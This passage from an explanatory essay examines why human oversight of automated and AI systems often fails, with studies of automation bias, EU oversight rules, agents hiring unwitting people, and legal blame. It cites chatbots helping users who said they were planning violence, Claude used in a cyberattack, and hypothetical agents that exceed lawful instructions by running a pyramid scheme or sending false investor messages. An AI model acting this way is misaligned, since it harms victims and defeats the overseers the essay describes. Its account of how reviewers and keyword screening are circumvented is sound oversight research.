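People are also more likely to miss things that are rare. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had participants look for objects in cluttered images, much as airport screeners do. Participants missed 7% of the targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when one image in a hundred did. In the example, only one request in a thousand is harmful.

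The reviewer may still be worth having. Leaving aside the time spent reading, preventing six harms outweighs raising 200 false alarms if each harm is more than about 33 times as bad as a false alarm. Deleting a customer database is easily that much worse than making an engineer wait ten minutes. But the reviewer would need about 28 hours to read 10,000 requests at ten seconds each.

A company could have software pass on only the 300 most suspicious requests. If these include nine of the ten harmful ones and the reviewer's error rates stay the same, the reviewer stops about five harmful requests and six harmless ones. Nearly half the stops are correct, which gives the reviewer a reason to keep reading, and there is time to spend more than five minutes on each request. The error rates probably wouldn't stay the same, because harmless requests that software flags often look suspicious to people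 too. Nobody would review the tenth harmful request.

### Bainbridge's ironies

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why people in charge of automated systems such as chemical plants and flight decks often can't control them. Designers automate whatever they can and leave the rest to the operator, who usually has to watch the automatic controls and take over when they fail. Bainbridge argued that both tasks are close to impossible.

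After about half an hour, even highly motivated people can't keep their attention on a display where almost nothing happens. An alarm can take over the monitoring, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm has failed. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without taking them in. Operators also can't check the computer's decisions one by one, because the company installed it to decide faster and take more into account than they can. They can only judge whether its decisions look acceptable.

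Taking over is no easier. Physical skills fade without use, so an operator who has spent years watching may overcorrect and make the process oscillate. Operators who ran a plant by hand used to come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what it was doing. An emergency leaves no time for that, and because the plant is behaving strangely, the operator needs more skill than usual.

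Bainbridge suggested letting operators run the process by hand for part of each shift, or practise on a simulator. Systems that rarely need human intervention may therefore need the most spending on training. Where shutting down is simple and low-cost, the system should do it automatically. If people must monitor a computer's decisions in detail, the computer should make them at a pace and by a method that people can follow, even when this is less efficient. Bainbridge also found it ironic to train operators to follow instructions and then rely on them to supply the intelligence. The same irony arises when a company designs a person's job as if for a component and later calls it oversight.

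Her paper is mainly an argument, and the controllers it describes followed fixed rules. A current AI agent can explain its plan and answer questions, which should help someone new to the situation. But the explanation comes from the system under review, and a fluent explanation may make people less likely to look further.

### What control takes

A person who is supposed to control a system needs time, information, skill, authority to stop it, and some assurance that they won't lose their job for stopping it. If any one of these is missing, the person may become a component that approves whatever the system produces.

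In 2023 ProPublica reported on a system at the American health insurer Cigna that picked out claims for its doctors to reject. Over two months in 2022, they rejected more than 300,000, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna replied that the process speeds up payment for common, cheap tests and that patients had already received the care. But nobody can read a medical file in 1.2 seconds. Cigna could have hired more doctors, but extra staff don't help when a system acts within milliseconds. Carnegie Council's *Seven Myths of Using the Term "Human on the Loop"* (2021) emphasises this limit. For failures that fast, Bainbridge wanted a reliable automatic response. If engineers couldn't build one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought the plant shouldn't be built.

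The operators of the Three Mile Island nuclear plant had the time and authority to act in 1979, but their control panel was misleading. A valve had stuck open and was letting cooling water escape. The panel light showed only that a signal to close had been sent to the valve, but the operators took it to mean that the valve was shut, and the leak went on for more than two hours. A dispatcher who reads the agent's summary of a route has a similar problem, because "shop confirmed open" may mean that somebody checked today or only that a passer-by once photographed the shop with its lights on.

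An overseer's skill can decline even while they work every day. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish clinics that had introduced AI to highlight possible growths during colonoscopies. In examinations done without the AI, the share in which doctors found an adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% before the clinics introduced it to 22.4% afterward. The study included 1,443 patients and didn't assign them at random, so the later patients may have had fewer growths. But the drop appeared within months and fits the pattern Bainbridge predicted.

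Authority matters because people often see problems they aren't allowed to stop. In one intensive care unit at Johns Hopkins Hospital, nurses could see doctors skipping hygiene steps when inserting catheters into large veins. The hospital introduced a checklist and told the nurses to halt the procedure if a doctor missed a step. Berenholtz and colleagues (2004) reported that infections fell from 11.3 per 1,000 catheter days to zero over almost five years. The nurses' new power explains only part of the improvement, because the hospital made several other changes at the same time and infections in a comparison unit also fell, from 5.7 to 1.6. The staff who reviewed Luna's recommendation to dismiss a worker had the authority to reject it, since they ran the company.

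People who have the authority to overrule a system may rarely use it. In Poland, from 2014, software sorted unemployed people into three groups that determined what help they could get. Clerks at the job centres could change the result, but according to the digital rights group Panoptykon, they did so in only 0.58% of cases. They lacked the time to examine the result, worried about what their supervisors would say, or assumed that the computer was objective. Nobody had shown that the software was accurate enough to justify so few changes, and Poland later scrapped the system.

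### Experiments on automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when other evidence shows it to be wrong. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes two forms of it in older automated systems: people act on a machine's bad advice, and they overlook problems it fails to flag. The report also finds evidence of the bias with AI, and notes that its size appears to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the result.

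Qazi and colleagues (2025) tested 44 doctors in Pakistan who had each taken 20 hours of training in using AI, including how to evaluate its answers critically. Each doctor worked through six cases with recommendations from a language model. Half the doctors received recommendations with planted errors in three of the cases. Those doctors scored 73.3% on diagnostic reasoning, against 84.9% for the others. They also missed out on three pieces of good advice, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gap came from bias toward the AI's answers. They might have scored no better without AI.

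*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a paper on automation bias in pathology, describes a cleaner method. The person first answers alone, then sees the machine's suggestion and answers again. Researchers count the cases in which a correct first answer becomes a wrong one. In a 2024 experiment of this kind, Rosbach and colleagues asked 28 trained pathology experts to estimate the share of tumour cells in tissue images, and found that such switches occurred at a rate of 7%. The experts did better overall with the AI than without it. Time pressure didn't make the switches more common, though it seemed to make the resulting errors larger.

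Seven per cent is far below the 86% of testers who let a dangerous command through, but both the tasks and the people were very different. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. Five of the nine used Mechanical Turk workers on tasks in which they had no stake or special knowledge, such as predicting whether a defendant would reoffend. All four that found no bias had experts doing something close to their real work. Where such experts did show the bias, it was much weaker.

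This suggests that many experiments measured what happens when people have no reason to care. That is only partly reassuring, since many real reviewers have no reason to care either. Someone paid a few cents per item to approve content for a client they can't name is more like the Mechanical Turk worker than the pathologist.

Looking things up doesn't reliably help either. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports two studies in which people judged an AI system's answers, knowing that it was usually right but sometimes wrong. In one, people became more confident in the system's answers after doing research online, even when the answers were wrong. Showing people arguments for both possible answers helped them when the system was wrong, but it didn't help overall.

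People can also ignore a system's output when they should take it into account. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) cites research on judges in Kentucky who changed their decisions when they got a risk-scoring tool, then gradually returned to their old habits. A low rate of agreement with the system is therefore no better proof of human control than a high rate.

### Where human review has improved results

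Some of the best evidence in favour of human review comes from a software fault in a child welfare system. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, software gives a risk score to each report of possible child abuse or neglect, and a call worker decides whether to investigate. For a time, a technical error made the software display some wrong scores. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) found that the workers were less likely to follow the score when it was wrong, although they didn't know about the error.

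These workers had most of what the Cigna doctors lacked. They had spoken to the caller, could look up the family's records, and had the authority to decide. They knew things about the case that the score left out, so their mistakes differed from the software's.

A broader review, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), reached a similar result by combining 106 experiments that tested people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did worse than whichever was better alone. It did better where people alone were more accurate than the AI, and worse where the AI was more accurate. Current models beat people at many more tasks than the models in these experiments did, so adding a human reviewer probably now lowers accuracy on more tasks. *Confirmation bias* reaches a similar conclusion after reanalysing earlier, more hopeful research. Human reviewers in that research had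 probably done well because they knew things the models didn't, an advantage that shrinks as models improve.

Human review is most promising where the reviewer has information that the system lacks. For example, a dispatcher who knows that a shop's owner is retiring can improve the route plan, but one who has only the system's summary probably can't.

Asking people about things they have a view on also helps. Claude Code's users approve 97% of single commands but reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for a whole job. Some of those rejections are surely about taste rather than safety, but a user who rejects a plan has read it and is steering the agent.

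*What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?* (2026) proposes other ways of keeping medical reviewers active. The software would show its confidence level, give explanations that the doctor has to evaluate, and require a documented confirmation before a result enters the patient's record. Bainbridge's remark about logs is a good reason to doubt the last measure, since a doctor can confirm a result without thinking about it. The paper's call to maintain pathologists' own skills looks more useful, although a hospital would have to pay for them to practice skills that, with the AI, they don't need on most days.

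### Nine jobs for a human in the loop

People are involved for reasons other than improving accuracy. Crootof and colleagues list nine jobs that a person may be put in the loop to do, and some of them require no control.

| Job | What the person is there for | Could someone who always approves do it? |
|---|---|---|
| Corrective | Fixing errors and bias, fitting rules to the case | No |
| Resilience | Taking over or shutting down in an emergency | No |
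| Justificatory | Giving reasons for a decision | Only by making them up |
| Dignitary | Sparing people from being handled purely by a machine | Hardly |
| Accountability | Being answerable for the outcome | They can take the blame |
| Stand-in | Serving as proof that somebody did something about the risk | Yes |
| Friction | Slowing the system down | A little |
| "Warm body" | Keeping a human job in existence | Yes |
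| Interface | Helping users deal with the system | Partly |

The judgements in the last column are rough, but they explain how an organisation that wanted a stand-in can be satisfied with an overseer who never stops anything. This becomes a problem when the public believes the overseer is correcting errors.

Crootof and colleagues use the term "MABA-MABA trap" for policymakers' assumption that adding a person to an automated process will combine the strengths of both. The combination can just as easily have the weaknesses of both, as when a self-driving car hands control to a passenger moments before a crash. Crootof and colleagues want lawmakers to decide what the person's job is and then regulate the whole arrangement, including the displays, the handovers and the training. American rules for railways and nuclear reactors already do some of this.

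### Green's argument that oversight can legitimise a bad system

Ben Green, who studies government use of algorithms, surveyed 41 policies that prescribe human oversight in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). Most of them, he argued, rely on people to catch an algorithm's mistakes, but the evidence suggests that people mostly can't. Yet the promise of a human overseer makes it acceptable to use an algorithm that would otherwise look too risky or controversial, without fixing its faults. When something goes wrong, the front-line worker who was supposed to catch it is also a convenient person to blame.

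In the example of the 10,000 requests, the reviewer prevents six of the ten harms the system would cause without one. But suppose a public agency would have refused to use the system without a reviewer. Then the agency uses it only because the reviewer is there, and the right comparison is between four harms and none.

Green would require an agency to show, before adopting an algorithm, that using one is appropriate at all and that the proposed oversight works in tests with real people. The public could then review the agency's case.

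Green's rule seems right for decisions such as cutting off somebody's benefits. But an agency that refuses a system may also give up some good it would do, and the officials it would replace never had to pass such a test. An agency that decides slowly and badly by hand could use the rule to justify continuing. A fair comparison is with what would happen without the system, so somebody has to measure the old way of deciding too.

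### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The European Commission's *Article 14* sets out the AI Act's rule that people must be able to oversee high-risk AI systems effectively. Overseers must be able to understand what a system can and can't do, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and halt the system with a "stop" button or something similar. They must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias. The doctors in Qazi's experiment had training in this, so awareness alone is probably a weak protection.

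When a system identifies someone remotely by their face or other physical features, at least two competent people must separately confirm the match before anyone acts on it. But they may well make the same mistake if both look at the same blurred picture beside the same suggested name. National or EU law can also waive the requirement for police, border control, migration and asylum, where a wrong match may do the most damage.

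None of this applies yet. The rules for most high-risk systems were due to apply in August 2026, but in July the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed them. Article 14 will apply from December 2, 2027 to the sensitive uses listed in the Act, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in products such as medical devices. Systems already on the market by the date that applies to them are exempt unless their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030.

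### The Platform Work Directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2831 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), known as the Platform Work Directive, should give people who work through apps stronger protection. It covers digital labour platforms, such as those for food delivery, that use automated monitoring or decisions to organise paid work in the EU. A human must make any decision to restrict, suspend or close a worker's account, and the platform must give the worker written reasons by the day the decision takes effect. If the worker asks for a review, the platform must reply in writing within two weeks. If the decision infringed the worker's rights, the platform must correct it or pay compensation.

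The directive also protects the overseers themselves, which Article 14 of the AI Act does not.

| What control takes | AI Act, Article 14 | Platform Work Directive, Article 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Not mentioned | "Sufficient human resources" |
| Information | Able to monitor the system and interpret its output | Not spelled out |
| Skill | Understands the system's abilities and limits | Competence and training |
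| Authority | Can override the output and stop the system | Can override automated decisions |
| No penalty | Not mentioned | Protection from dismissal and discipline |

A Polish clerk with this protection might have changed more than 0.58% of the results. But the directive gives it to the people who oversee and evaluate the automated systems, and doesn't expressly extend it to whoever decides to close an account. It also doesn't set a minimum time for that decision. A platform could employ one person to confirm hundreds of closures an hour and argue that a human had made each decision. A court might well disagree, given the requirement for enough staff, but a worker would first have to find out how long the person had spent on the decision.

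The rules also have gaps for people hired by AI agents. Neither Luna's shop nor Mona's café in Stockholm is a labour platform, so the directive wouldn't cover a dismissal at either. A marketplace such as RentAHuman might count as a platform for jobs in the EU. The directive's duties would then fall on the marketplace, not on the agent that turned down a passer-by's photograph.

Member states had until December 2, 2026 to write the directive into national law, and all but four missed the deadline, according to *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery* (Stawiska, 2026). The day before the deadline, *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026) named three of the four, Italy, Slovakia and Estonia. The fourth was apparently Lithuania, which *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és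 csomagszállítók védelmét* (Haász, 2026) lists with them. About half of the other countries were still debating their laws. About 43 million people in the EU work through apps, and most of them can't yet rely on the new rules, because a directive binds governments, and a worker generally can't enforce it against a private company until the national law exists.

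## Misuse and blame when helpers do not know the whole plan

The passer-by who photographed the shop could not check who wanted the picture. A burglar could have sent her the same request for the same $10, and her photograph would have been just as useful to him.

Suppose the burglar also pays one person to ask when the shop closes on Sundays and another to rent a van. Each job is legal and ordinary, and none of the three helpers knows about the other two. Splitting a plan so that each helper sees only one part of it is called compartmentalisation. It works because the burglar can use what each helper sends back without the helper knowing what it is for, which is also one of the conditions for being a component. He never has to meet the helpers, so if the police question the photographer, she can show them only a message and a payment.

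Compartmentalisation isn't suspicious in itself. The client that kept its name from Katya, who wrote marking schemes for an AI model, may just have been hiding its plans from competitors. Compartmentalisation also has a drawback for whoever divides up the work, because helpers who don't know the plan can't correct it. The photographer may notice a large dog behind the counter, but she has no reason to mention it.

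### Saboteurs recruited online

Human recruiters can also divide a plan among helpers who each know only their own part. Since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, its intelligence services have recruited people across Europe, often online, to photograph infrastructure, put up posters and set fire to buildings. *More of the Same. Russia's Crime-Terror Nexus* (2026), from ICCT, a counter-terrorism research centre in The Hague, counts 151 incidents and 172 perpetrators up to February 2026. About 95% of the perpetrators had no formal tie to Russian intelligence, and nearly all of them did it for money. Recruiters often began with a simple task for a very small payment, then offered more money for more serious tasks.

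In Lithuania in September 2024, two people tried to burn equipment at a company that supplies Ukraine's army. A different pair tried again and failed to ignite it. The network behind the attempts also used an intermediary in Spain and sent a Cuban citizen, who had taken part in neither attempt, to assess the damage.

ICCT found that roughly 90% of these recruits acted with at least one other person. Schuurman (2026), in *Mapping Russia's covert low-level agent networks in Europe*, analysed 145 recruits and found that more than a third took part in several operations. The popular image of them as lone, single-use strangers is therefore partly wrong. The networks were hierarchical and compartmentalised, with handlers and intermediaries between the recruits and the intelligence officers, though careless officers sometimes exposed direct links to themselves.

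Many recruits didn't know who they were working for, especially the youngest, some of whom were 16 or 17. In one case, handlers advertised a bounty in a white supremacist chat group and falsely claimed that people of colour lived in the house they wanted attacked. But anyone who sets fire to a house knows it is a crime, even if they don't know who the client is. Recruits are more likely to be unaware that the job is a crime when they are asked to take a photograph or deliver a parcel.

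The method also rarely succeeds, which is why an Estonian security expert quoted in The Week's *The secret lives of Russian saboteurs* calls it "trash fishing". Even a failed attack creates fear and uses up police time, as an expert points out in RUSI's *Russia's 'disposable' saboteurs spread chaos across Europe* (2026), so failure may not bother the organisers much. Still, Poland's security service reported in May that Russia was moving from cheap one-time recruits to organised crime networks (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

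These counts include only people whom investigators identified and linked to Russia. Germany recorded 320 suspected sabotage attempts in 2025, and the authorities rarely identified who was responsible. Helpers who did something minor and never understood it are probably the least likely to appear in the data.

### What an AI agent could change

A human handler has to find recruits, write to them and negotiate pay. An AI agent could do this for hundreds of people at once, in any language and at little cost. It could also replace the handler, who might otherwise refuse the job or go to the police. *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* argues that criminals used to need dark-web forums or personal contacts to find helpers, and that a marketplace with an API removes much of that difficulty.

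Asking more people also creates more potential witnesses. If each person has a 1% chance of reporting a suspicious request, there is about a 60% chance that at least one of 90 people will report it. This risk deters an organiser who asks openly for arson, but not one whose requests look like ordinary errands. An AI agent may also leave better evidence than a human handler, because its instructions and messages can remain on a company's servers. An organiser who runs an open model on their own computer avoids leaving those records with a company.

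The agent itself might refuse to help, but not reliably. When researchers from the Center for Countering Digital Hate and CNN posed as people planning violence, eight of ten chatbots helped in more than half of their responses.

So far, the evidence from RentAHuman mostly concerns people with bad intentions who used software to post their requests. Mehta and Deshkumar describe misuse by an agent acting on its own as only "partially observed". Their examples include a coding assistant's account that posted pieces of a larger job, but they can't rule out that a person was behind the account. They found no case of an attacker hijacking somebody else's agent to hire people. Other marketplaces had serious problems before RentAHuman, and Mehta and Deshkumar cite research that classed about 30% of jobs on Freelancer.com as abusive.

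AI agents have separately shown some of the abilities they would need to commit a crime through unwitting helpers. In 2025, hackers used Claude to carry out much of a cyberattack on about thirty targets, which succeeded against a few of them, and in 2026 the agent Luna hired painters and shop staff. Neither case shows an agent deciding to commit a crime and hiring people to carry out parts of it unknowingly.

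### Krook's AI criminal mastermind

Krook (2026), in *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, asks who would be guilty if an agent did this. He works mainly with English law, where most serious crimes require both a guilty act and a guilty mind.

In law, an innocent agent is a person (not an AI agent) whom somebody else uses to carry out a crime and who lacks the guilty mind. Oxford University Press gives the example of a postman who unknowingly delivers a letter bomb. The law treats the sender as having committed the crime personally, and the postman is guilty of nothing. A passer-by who photographs a shop for a burglar without knowing the plan would be in the same position as the postman, but she could lose that protection if she suspected a crime and deliberately avoided asking.

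Krook's introduction sets out three scenarios. In one, an agent with a lawful goal commits a crime to achieve it. In another, nobody can identify the user. In the third, a user sets a team of agents to work and those agents hire people, so that instructions pass through several layers. The paper later adds a single user who intends the crime and a group of users with no clear leader. Krook reaches these verdicts:

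| Scenario | User | Developer | Person hired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent exceeds a lawful instruction | Not liable | Not liable | Depends on knowledge |
| User intends the crime | Liable | Possibly, for negligence | Depends on knowledge |
| User is unknown | Not liable | Unlikely | Depends on knowledge |
| Group of users | Depends on intent | Unlikely | Depends on knowledge |
| Team of agents | Depends on intent | Very unlikely | Depends on knowledge |

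The AI agent is never liable because it is not a legal person. Krook doesn't want to change that, since a punished agent could start again under a new account.

To illustrate the first scenario, Krook imagines a user who tells an agent to "make me lots of money". The agent designs a pyramid scheme and hires people to register the company and organise the meetings. The user wanted something legal, the developer didn't foresee the scheme, and the people hired may have thought it was a normal business. Under the innocent agent doctrine, a bomber is guilty rather than the postman who unknowingly delivers the bomb, but here no person knowingly used the helpers to commit a crime.

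Of the 20 outcomes Krook counts, one is clear liability, ten depend on the facts and nine are no liability. This count makes the liability gap look larger than it is. Five of the nine are verdicts on the AI agent, and a crime can still be punished when the tool used to commit it isn't liable. An unknown user is a problem more for detectives than for lawmakers, since failing to identify an arsonist doesn't show that the law on arson is inadequate. With a group of users or a team of agents, the difficult question is again whether anyone is liable when nobody intended the crime.

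### Testing the argument against existing law

English law often already covers cases where the user intends the crime, and in one respect it goes further than Krook says. He writes that people who assisted a planned robbery are immune if the user abandons the plan, unless they encouraged the robbery. According to the Crown Prosecution Service's *Secondary Liability*, the Serious Crime Act 2007 covers assistance even if the crime never happens, so supplying a crowbar in the belief that it will be used for a burglary can be an offence.

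The law is narrower in another respect. Krook relies on a 1985 case for the rule that a user who foresaw that a worse crime was possible is guilty of it. The UK Supreme Court rejected that rule in *R v Jogee* in 2016, and foresight is now only evidence of intent. A user whose agent goes further than asked is therefore harder to convict than Krook suggests.

The guidance also shows that a helper can be guilty without knowing exactly which crime is planned. In a 1978 case, a man guided a car full of attackers to their target without knowing whether they planned a shooting or a bombing. He was guilty because he intended to help with one of the crimes they might commit. Compartmentalisation therefore protects helpers who don't know there is a crime, but may not protect those missing only the details.

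The hardest case remains the agent that goes beyond a lawful instruction. The Law Commission's *AI and the Law* (2025), a discussion paper from the body that reviews the law of England and Wales, gives the example of a company that lets an AI system write to investors. The system learns that false statements sell more, and nobody checks the messages. To convict the company, a prosecutor would have to show that it knew about the false statements or unreasonably took a risk it was aware of, and either could be difficult to prove.

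Victims may still get compensation. In negligence law, even a very small risk can be foreseeable, and nobody needs to have predicted exactly how the harm would occur. But a company that took every reasonable precaution may owe nothing. The Law Commission adds that this isn't necessarily a fault in the law, since people also cause plenty of harm for which no one is liable.

Krook would close the gap partly by making users and the people hired strictly liable, meaning liable even without a guilty mind, when the risk was common knowledge. One model for this is the Animals Act 1971, which makes the keeper of a dangerous animal liable for the damage it does. Krook would also make it a crime to knowingly bypass an AI model's safeguards. Developers would face strict liability for harms to society at large, much as chemical manufacturers do for pollution, and courts could infer a company's recklessness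 from poor safety practices.

Strict liability makes the most sense for people who can reduce the risk. A developer can test the agent, and a user can limit what it may spend or whom it may hire. The passer-by can only refuse, and to be safe she would have to refuse every request for a photograph. Krook's other proposal for people like her, a duty to take reasonable care, is much better. She should be suspicious if an agent asks her to receive a large sum of money, but not if it asks whether a shop is open. Krook recognises that the proposed crime of bypassing safeguards would need an exception for researchers.

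### How blame gets lost and where it lands

Large organisations had this difficulty long before AI. The political theorist Dennis Thompson called it the problem of many hands, in which so many people contribute to a result that it is hard, even in principle, to say who is responsible. Thompson (2017) argues in *Designing Responsibility* that blaming only the organisation lets careless individuals escape blame, while blaming only individuals can punish people who couldn't have prevented the harm.

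Thompson rejects the excuse "If I hadn't done it, someone else would have." The claim is often true of a component, because being replaceable is part of the definition of a component. If the passer-by turns the burglar down, the next person with a phone may accept. But if the claim excused her, it would also excuse the next person, and nobody would be responsible. Ignorance is a better excuse, provided it is neither deliberate nor negligent. If mistakes of a certain kind were likely, a manager can't plead ignorance merely because the exact mistake was unpredictable.

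Even when each person takes a fair share of the blame, their combined blame may not account for all the harm. Thompson proposes appointing people in advance to watch for faults in how the organisation works and to correct them or recommend changes. If they neglect this, it is clear whom to hold responsible next time. These overseers must be independent, but they also need inside knowledge, which they often get from the colleagues they are supposed to judge.

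When an automated system fails, blame often goes to the person closest to the failure, even if that person had limited control over the system. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares this person to the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the driver, because absorbing the blame protects the system's reputation.

One of Elish's cases is the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The car's software failed to recognise the woman as a pedestrian, and Uber's system had disabled the automatic braking that came with the car. A safety driver sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency, a job that people do badly after watching for a long time. *Operational Agency* (2026) recounts that prosecutors found no basis for charging Uber with a crime but charged the driver.

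The driver bore some responsibility. Police believed she had been streaming a television show, and an attentive driver might have braked in time. Elish's point is that she received too large a share of the blame, because other people had decided how the software worked and what to ask of her.

Elish also gives a counterexample, the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. The blame went to its manufacturer. The operators had no way to see the fault, and investigators had traced it before the story became public. A few chosen cases can't show how often people are blamed unfairly, but they suggest that the people at the controls are most at risk when an accident makes news before anyone understands it. The assistant blamed in a headline for the Waymo car passing a school bus was in that position.

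A person hired by an agent may have even less control than a safety driver. But if the agent's user is unknown, she may be the only human the police can find, and Krook warns that the police would have a strong incentive to hold her responsible.

### Disclosure, screening and a named principal

Telling people that the requester is an AI would be a useful start, though RentAHuman's labels have been unreliable. With an accurate label, workers would know that an instruction might be a machine's mistake and that they may need to ask who is behind it, but they still wouldn't know what the job is for. The saboteurs' handlers were human, so labeling them correctly would not have protected anyone.

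Public warnings can tell potential recruits what the jobs are for. In September 2025, Germany began a campaign urging people not to become disposable agents, according to Grey Dynamics, an intelligence firm. The campaign may help teenagers who think they are just delivering a parcel, but it will probably do less for people who already know the job is illegal and want the money.

Marketplaces can also screen tasks. Mehta and Deshkumar tested rules that search each RentAHuman listing for suspicious words. These rules suit crude requests, such as an offer to buy social media accounts, but a request to photograph a shop contains no suspicious words. Detecting a compartmentalised plan would require comparing a requester's jobs, and even that fails if the requester spreads them over several accounts or sites.

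The third safeguard is to require a named person or company behind every agent. Krook discusses proposals to give agents IDs that lead back to a human, and to group one user's agents into a kind of corporation that courts could fine. This would help most when the user is unknown. It would also give victims someone to sue when an agent exceeds its instructions, and it fits Thompson's advice to settle responsibility before anything goes wrong. There is no direct evidence yet that it would reduce crime. Investigators could sometimes trace the sabotage networks upwards when officers left a trail, but that is only indirect support.

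Naming a principal is useful only if that person has real control over the agent. Four of the RentAHuman listings sought people to act under somebody else's identity or lend their own, at a median of $60 an hour. If the rule required only a name, an agent could hire someone to lend theirs. The named principal should therefore have to prove their identity, be able to stop the agent, and have enough money or insurance to pay for the harm it does.

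## What refusal can achieve, and what changes when people are no longer needed

If the principal is named, the police have someone to question after a burglary. A passer-by who suspects what the photograph is for can act earlier by turning the job down. But if the next person with a phone takes the picture, the burglar may not notice the first person's refusal.

### "If I don't do it, someone else will"

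The philosopher Jonathan Glover examined this excuse in *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (1975). In one of his examples, a scientist takes a job developing chemical weapons. The scientist agrees that it would be better if nobody did this work, but points out, correctly, that somebody else will take the job if he refuses. Glover notes that the same excuse would cover a hired killer. But anyone who judges actions by their consequences will find it hard to refute, because the weapons get developed either way.

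Asking "What if everyone did that?" doesn't help much. Following the philosopher David Lyons, Glover argues that a fair description of taking a weapons job has to include that an equally qualified person is waiting to take it. If everyone in that position accepted, there would be no more weapons than if they had all refused and their replacements had done the work.

A better reply is that "someone else will" is usually a guess. Suppose the burglar's agent has twenty minutes to find somebody and asks people one at a time, giving each half a minute, so it can ask 40 people. If 5% of people accept and the first person asked refuses, there is a 14% chance that none of the other 39 will accept. If the person refusing is the twentieth asked, there is a 36% chance that none of the remaining 20 will accept.

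If there is time for another 90 requests, her refusal has only a 1% chance of stopping the photograph. That chance may still justify refusing. She gives up $10, but if the burglary would cost the shopkeeper $5,000 and can't happen without the photograph, her refusal prevents an expected loss of about $50.

The replacement may also be slower or worse at the job, especially if the job takes a rare skill. Glover points out that the scientist who refuses can look for more useful research, while the person who replaces him might not have done anything useful otherwise.

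### Effects too small to notice

Other excuses rely on a contribution being tiny. Glover imagines 100 armed bandits who each steal one villager's lunch, a bowl of 100 beans. The next week they feel guilty, so each bandit takes one bean from every bowl. Nobody notices the loss of one bean, but the villagers still go hungry. Each bandit has again taken 100 beans, so Glover counts each as responsible for a hundredth of the total harm, or one lunch.

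Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2021), a set of lecture notes on the essay, contrasts such cases with elections, where a sharp boundary separates winning from losing and a vote has no direct effect unless it changes the result. Labelling pictures for a surveillance system is more like taking beans, because one label among millions improves the system too little to measure.

The philosopher Derek Parfit went further in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). In one of his cases, two people shoot a third at the same moment, and either bullet would have killed him, so neither shooter made a difference to whether he died. Parfit concluded that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together cause harm, even if it causes none by itself. So if the burglar hires two photographers in case one picture comes out blurred, neither can use the other as an excuse. This argument less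 clearly covers the scientist, whose replacement never had to do anything.

### Refusals that other people hear about

A scientist who refuses weapons work on principle may make colleagues hesitate to accept it. Glover calls such an effect a spiral when it reinforces itself, as in a run on a currency, where each sale gives others a reason to sell.

A passer-by who declines a task on her phone doesn't prompt others to refuse, because the next person doesn't know she declined. A marketplace could change this by showing how many people had refused a job and why. Requesters would dislike it, and some people would refuse for bad reasons, but a worker who saw that thirty others had found a job suspicious would know something the task description left out.

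These side effects don't always favour refusing. Glover admits that a scientist with no influence, a large family and little chance of other work might do more good by taking the job. Many crowd workers are in a similar position.

### Responsibility without making a difference

Some people would refuse even if they were certain that refusing would change nothing. Glover names this attitude after Alexander Solzhenitsyn, who said in his Nobel lecture that lies might come into the world and even rule it, but not through him.

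Glover admires people who live this way but thinks the principle can lead them to the wrong decision. He uses an example from the philosopher Bernard Williams, in which soldiers are about to shoot twenty captives and offer to free nineteen if a visitor shoots one. If the visitor refuses, all twenty die. Glover thinks a visitor who refuses for the sake of his integrity cares too much about his own virtue.

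That criticism hardly applies to the passer-by, since her refusal harms nobody. It is more serious for a careful content moderator who resigns in protest and leaves the queue to someone who approves everything without reading it.

### Stanislav Petrov's five missiles

A few people have held positions where one refusal could matter enormously. Just after midnight on September 26, 1983, Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet lieutenant colonel, was on duty in a bunker near Moscow when a new satellite system reported an American missile launch, then four more. Petrov was supposed to pass such warnings up the chain of command, but he told his superiors it was a false alarm. He thought a real attack would involve far more than five missiles, he distrusted the new system, and ground radar had picked up nothing. The satellites had apparently mistaken sunlight on high clouds for rocket engines.

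Petrov couldn't launch anything himself, and his superiors might have waited for radar to confirm the attack, so nobody knows how close the world came to nuclear war. But Soviet leaders feared an American first strike and would have had only minutes to decide. If he reduced the chance of nuclear war by even one in a thousand, he did more good than most people do in a lifetime.

The army had designed the post so that the officer would work as a component. He received a signal in a set form and passed on a warning, and another officer could have taken the shift. Petrov later said the others on his team were professional soldiers trained to obey orders, and he believed any of them would have reported an attack.

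Yet nobody could have replaced Petrov during those few minutes, his superiors were relying on his report, and he knew enough about the system to doubt it. Most people working as components have none of these advantages, and even in Petrov's bunker, most shifts passed without a decision that mattered.

*Keep humans in the loop*, an essay by Elliot McKernon based on ideas from Justin Shovelain, describes such positions by drawing an organisation as a network, with people as points and their interactions as lines. Removing certain points would split the network into separate parts. Others are at the edge, with a single connection. The essay recommends automating the jobs at the edge first, because people in the connecting positions can object to harm before it spreads. The passer-by is at the edge, while Petrov connected the satellites to the people who could order a launch.

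### What people need to refuse together

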